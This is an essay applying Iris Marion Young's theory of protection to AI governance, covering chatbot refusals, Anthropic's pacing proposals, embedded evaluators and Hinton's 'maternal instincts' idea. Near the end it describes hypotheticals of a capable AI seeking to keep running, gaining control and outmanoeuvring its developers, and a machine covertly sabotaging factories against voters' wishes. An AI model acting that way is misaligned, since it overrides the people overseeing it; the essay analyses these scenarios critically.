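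The distinction is still useful because it shows where Young's argument applies. A commission that warns of China speaks much like the protector Young describes. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that an official who makes developers report their test results is doing what regulators of aircraft and medicines do every day. They think AI would probably have to be securitized before the government could register, monitor and control every model above some level of ability.

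They do not regard threat-based talk as always harmful or risk-based talk as always safe. If the United States makes companies guard their models against Chinese theft, the same protections also keep those models from terrorists. Officials who talk constantly about risk can leave people feeling permanently insecure, with no enemy whose defeat would end the emergency.

### Who speaks in the newspapers

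Feminist readings of existential risk might seem the most likely place to find Young's work cited. In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horváthová (2025) examined British newspapers from the six months after ChatGPT's release. She found 196 relevant articles and read five closely. All five relied on male sources from the global north, and one of the few women mentioned appeared only because someone had misused her picture. Horváthová argues that technology is a source of male power and that the debate about existential risk therefore needs "a gendered lens."

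She doesn't cite Young, and she asks a different question, which is who gets to describe the danger. She says little about what people give up in exchange for safety. The people in the five articles she examines do resemble Young's household, with men who warn of danger and a woman who gets hurt. But the articles were chosen for their variety, so they can't show how common this pattern was. One rejected the idea of an AI apocalypse outright, and another called for democratic deliberation about AI.

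Horváthová openly opposes the focus on distant dangers, and she treats existential risk largely as a myth that has roots in science fiction and benefits AI companies. Both points are good reasons to check what executives say about their own products, but they don't settle whether the danger is real, because people can profit from a true warning and novelists sometimes imagine things that later happen. She also relies on a 2018 description of general AI as "the stuff of dreams," which was much easier to defend then than it is now.

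### When a refusal is paternalistic

The word "paternalism" also appears in this debate, as in Garber's (2025) *What Silicon Valley Knew About Tech-Bro Paternalism*, an *Atlantic* article about a television comedy, masculine entitlement and AI. Strictly, though, the word means only interference for a person's own good, and much of AI safety does not fit that definition.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes a case in which someone worried about another person's health buys an AI system that monitors him and reports back to her. If he understands the risk to his health and would rather have his privacy, she is imposing her own idea of what is good for him. He may put up with the monitoring because he depends on her, which is close to the position of Young's grateful dependents.

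Whether a chatbot's refusal is paternalistic depends on whom it protects. Suppose a man asks how to distill spirits at home, which can start a fire or leave poisonous methanol in the drink. If he lives alone on a farm and will drink the result himself, a company that makes its model refuse for his sake is treating him paternalistically. If he lives in an apartment building or plans to sell the bottles, the same refusal restricts him to protect his neighbors or customers, as drunk-driving laws restrict drivers to protect other people. The model usually cannot tell which situation he is in, so the company has to choose one rule for both.

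Most of the dangers in the companies' safety frameworks are of the second kind. A model that refuses to help with a biological weapon protects everyone the weapon might kill, and one that refuses to make sexual deepfakes protects women like the one in Harris's example. In these cases the company restricts the user mainly to protect other people, so the refusals are not paternalistic.

Safety rules that protect other people can still be unfair. City Journal's *Should We Pause AI?* imagines a user who asks for a detailed plan to rob a bank and turns out to be a novelist writing a heist story. A refusal would protect bank clerks at the novelist's expense. The clerks might think the rule too lax, and the novelist will probably think it too strict, but neither helped write it. People who write in African American English likewise have no part in setting a filter that mistakes their dialect for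 abuse. Their complaint would be just as valid if the filter had never been meant to benefit them, because they have no way to challenge the people who set it.

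## Young's questions put to AI companies, governments and caring machines

Young never wrote about AI companies. Applying her argument to them is an interpretation that nobody has tested. The main case here is the oversight in late 2026 of frontier AI companies, the few that build the most capable general-purpose models.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the most useful example because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written so much about the danger and who should control it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he named loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks, and called on the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, sets out five principles for American law.

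Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"*, summarizes the proposed rules for AI companies. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government, or testers it licensed, could block a release and even internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and they could not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security had kept up.

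### A protector who builds the danger

Amodei's reasoning has much in common with the household Young describes. It includes dangerous strangers, since one of his reasons for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. It also includes a careful man who faces the danger on everyone's behalf and keeps the most important judgment for himself. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely, and adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop." Everyone else would have to live with that belief without having any part in forming it.

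Unlike the leaders Young told citizens to distrust, he does not promise complete safety. He writes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, but that the right choices can make them "very small." Some safety researchers think even this is too hopeful. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, and wants a pause as soon as possible.

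The household comparison also fits less well because Young's protector guards against other men, while Amodei builds the technology he warns about. He defends this with a strategy he calls the Race to the Top. He expects that if one company builds AI carefully and does well, others will copy its methods to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. But he concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

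### Power and freedom

Young first asks how much power officials have. AI executives decide when to train a more capable model, whether to release it and how many precautions are enough, though they cannot arrest or search anybody. In November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. According to Parekh, Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

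Critics mostly complained that Amodei had offered too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he thinks the new proposals amount to slowing down to 85. Young would be at least as interested in who sets the speed, because a company that volunteers to wait ninety days can later cut the wait to ten, and the people affected can do little about either decision.

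An AI company's safety policy takes very little freedom from most people, who may have to wait for a new model or find that a chatbot refuses a request. In the case Young studied, by contrast, the immigrants whom officials detained after September 11 lost nearly all their freedom.

Most people have no say over the risk from AI. A woman can delete every AI app on her phone and still suffer if someone uses a model to shut down her hospital or design a virus. In Young's bargain, citizens trade away freedoms and rights they already had, but most people never had any control over this risk to trade, so the word "bargain" doesn't quite fit.

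A government that enforced a slowdown would raise the question about freedom again. Officials would need to inspect data centers and know who owns large numbers of AI chips. For now that would mostly burden a few very large companies. If advanced models became cheap enough to train in an ordinary office, officials would have to watch many more people to enforce the same rule, and Young's objection to the security state would apply much more strongly.

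### Who writes the rules

Procedures are hardly fair if one party makes the rules, applies them and judges whether it has complied. Anthropic is roughly in that position under its voluntary policy, and Amodei doesn't defend the arrangement as permanent. Stanton (2026) reports Amodei's warning that people should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves, in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. But legislation had largely stalled, and President Trump had dismissed calls for it. The Democrats, who were due to take control of Congress in January 2027, seemed more willing to legislate.

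*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Karpf (2026) had made a similar charge in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He thinks Amodei is sincere but notes that Anthropic already does the testing and auditing Amodei wants for everyone, so the rules would cost its rivals more.

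Sacks and Karpf draw nearly opposite conclusions from this. Sacks serves an administration that resists regulation, while Karpf wants the government to enforce rules that the industry did not write.

One can test the charge against what a captured law would probably contain, such as protection for the company from lawsuits, a ban on stricter state laws, and heavy paperwork for small competitors. Amodei's November outline has none of these. It covers only companies at or near the frontier. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) approvingly quotes passages in which Amodei says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the new law should not protect a company from liability.

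The charge better fits the confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. The bill would have overridden some state laws and let evaluators work without a license, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The November outline may reflect a real change of mind or only the backlash. Either way, the text that the company's lobbyists give legislators is better evidence of what it wants than an essay, which binds nobody.

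### What the government would have to prove

The same bill shows that due process and safety can conflict. It would let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so an official who disliked a company's politics could not block its model just by calling it dangerous. Young found this kind of check missing after 2001.

Safety advocates nevertheless called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, and they had a point. If a model can give someone real help in designing a pathogen, the danger is grave, but officials may not know whether anyone will try it next week or in three years, so they could not show that it was imminent. By the time they could, thieves might have copied the model. The company also holds much of the evidence, so the less it discloses, the harder it is for the government to win.

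Due process matters most where a mistake would do the most harm to the accused. A detainee can lose years of his life, while a company loses money if its release is delayed. American law already puts a heavier burden on companies in other fields. A drug manufacturer has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, without anyone having to prove that it is about to cause a catastrophe.

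Congress could therefore keep judicial review but drop the requirement that harm be imminent. It could let officials block a model for a few weeks on reasonable evidence and require them to justify any longer block at a prompt hearing. Companies would still be protected from arbitrary bans, and the public would not have to wait for protection until harm was imminent.

### What evaluators may publish

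Young's last question is how easily citizens can review decisions and hold the people who make them to account. In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, workspace in its offices and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it did this because it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, since some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see the unpublished material and tell the public their conclusions.

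Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto and removed nothing, but a reviewer who knows that the company can stop publication may write more cautiously. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic can no longer veto METR's reports, though it can still require some redactions.

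METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative," on the ground that it could accelerate other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are but cannot judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions. This matters because, as METR acknowledges, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

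If the evidence Anthropic redacted would help other companies build powerful models faster, hiding it may make everyone safer, but it would also protect Anthropic's lead. An outsider cannot tell how much each motive counted, and the company doesn't have to explain.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Few of the people Young saw deferring to the Bush administration could have examined its secret files and then contradicted it in public.

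OpenAI made similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Karpf expects such arrangements to fail. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. He predicts that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the company's engineers earn will eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001.

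The prediction about jobs may turn out wrong, but he is right about authority. A judge who reviews a surveillance order in a closed courtroom can refuse it, while METR cannot stop a training run. Amodei's proposed law would partly fix this by making evaluators compulsory and giving official testers the power to block a model. Evaluators could also pass the unredacted evidence to a public agency. Bank supervisors keep most of what they learn confidential but can still order a bank to change its conduct.

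### Has anyone accepted a bargain?

Reasonable evidence suggests that frontier companies offer something like Young's protection bargain. They warn of a grave danger, present themselves as best able to handle it, and limit what outsiders may publish. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signers object that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The organizers also object that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February. Signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress, so they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

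However, Amodei asks Congress to restrain him, whereas the protector Young describes wants people to trust his judgment. It is hard to see why someone who wanted only obedience would ask to be restrained.

The public's gratitude, its part of the bargain, is also missing. Young thought gratitude made citizens accept the security state, but Stanton reports that voters in the 2026 midterm elections sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI." They resent a protector they have no means of replacing, which differs from the grateful dependence Young described.

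On balance, the companies have a protector's power without the consent that made it effective in Young's account. Amodei's requests for binding law are good evidence about his intentions, but they have not yet reduced that power. Young's warning about kindly rulers applies because Karpf can believe in Amodei's conscience and still want somebody else to decide.

### Two kinds of racketeer

AI companies sell protection from a danger they help to create, and critics may be tempted to call this a racket. The racketeer whom Young borrowed from Peterson punishes people who refuse his protection. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the sociologist Charles Tilly instead defined a racketeer as someone who produces a danger and charges for the shield against it. He considered someone who supplies a shield but has little control over the danger a legitimate protector. Tilly thought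 many governments fit his definition of a racketeer because they provoked or invented the wars from which they promised to defend people.

Peterson's version fits AI companies badly. A citizen who campaigns against Anthropic might at worst lose her account, and the company has no police. Employees have had more to fear. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Evaluators can also lose access. These sanctions matter because insiders know the most, but they are much less severe than the violence Peterson had in mind.

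Tilly's version fits AI companies more closely. Amodei writes that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others have built carelessly or use maliciously. A hospital might pay for an AI system to protect its network from criminals who attack it with another AI system. If the same company makes both systems, it has helped to produce the danger and charged the hospital for protection from it.

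A great deal then depends on how much of the danger the company controls. Amodei can say that it controls little, because many others can build powerful AI and would carry on without Anthropic. But he admits that the company also pushes the field forward, and AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic therefore controls at least part of the danger.

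There is no good evidence, though, that any AI company creates danger in order to sell protection from it, and most customers buy the models for other purposes. Car manufacturers also make dangerous machines and charge for the brakes. People don't call this a racket, partly because governments set brake standards and injured pedestrians, who never chose to buy the car, can sue. AI companies will look less like Tilly's racketeer if the people they endanger gain similar rights.

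### From father to mother

In these cases, people do the protecting, even if they use machines. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants AI itself to protect people. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed that developers give AI "maternal instincts."

Hinton expects AI to become much more intelligent than people. He also thinks that a capable system will try to keep running and gain more control, because both help with almost any goal it might have. Developers who hope to keep such a system submissive would then fail, since it could get around them as easily as an adult bribes a small child with candy. The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. Her instincts make its crying hard to ignore, and she wants it to do well. He argued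 that a machine with similar instincts would not want to remove those instincts, because it would not want people to die. Hinton admitted that he did not know how to build such a machine.

Paul Thagard, a Canadian philosopher and cognitive scientist, objected that AI lacks the biology on which a mother's care depends. In mammals, hormones such as oxytocin help attach a mother to her young. Hinton could answer that people need the machine to act in their interest, whether or not it feels anything. That reply is fair, but it doesn't explain how to make the machine act that way. Evolution had millions of years to make maternal care fairly reliable, yet some mothers still neglect their children.

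Unlike Thagard's argument, Young's applies even if the engineering works. Her protector need not be a man, so replacing a father with a mother changes little by itself. A baby influences its mother, but she decides what its crying means and what to do about it. The baby cannot refuse a bath or dismiss her. Most parents expect their authority to end when the child grows up, but on Hinton's assumptions people would never catch up with the machine, so its authority over them would not end.

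The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, came closer to this concern than Thagard did. She told CNN that Hinton had framed the matter wrongly, and she called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

Hinton could reasonably reply that if a machine is far more intelligent than everyone else, a legal right to dismiss it may be useless, and its care could be all that keeps people safe. But then what the machine cares about matters a great deal. Developers who followed the care theorists Young drew on would try to build a machine that wanted people to stay free to refuse its help, even when it expected them to use that freedom badly.

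Suppose such a machine concludes that motorcycles kill too many people, but voters decide to keep them legal. If its only goal were to keep people alive, it might secretly arrange for the factories to run out of parts, but if it also respected people's right to refuse, it would tell them how many deaths it expected and let them keep their motorcycles.
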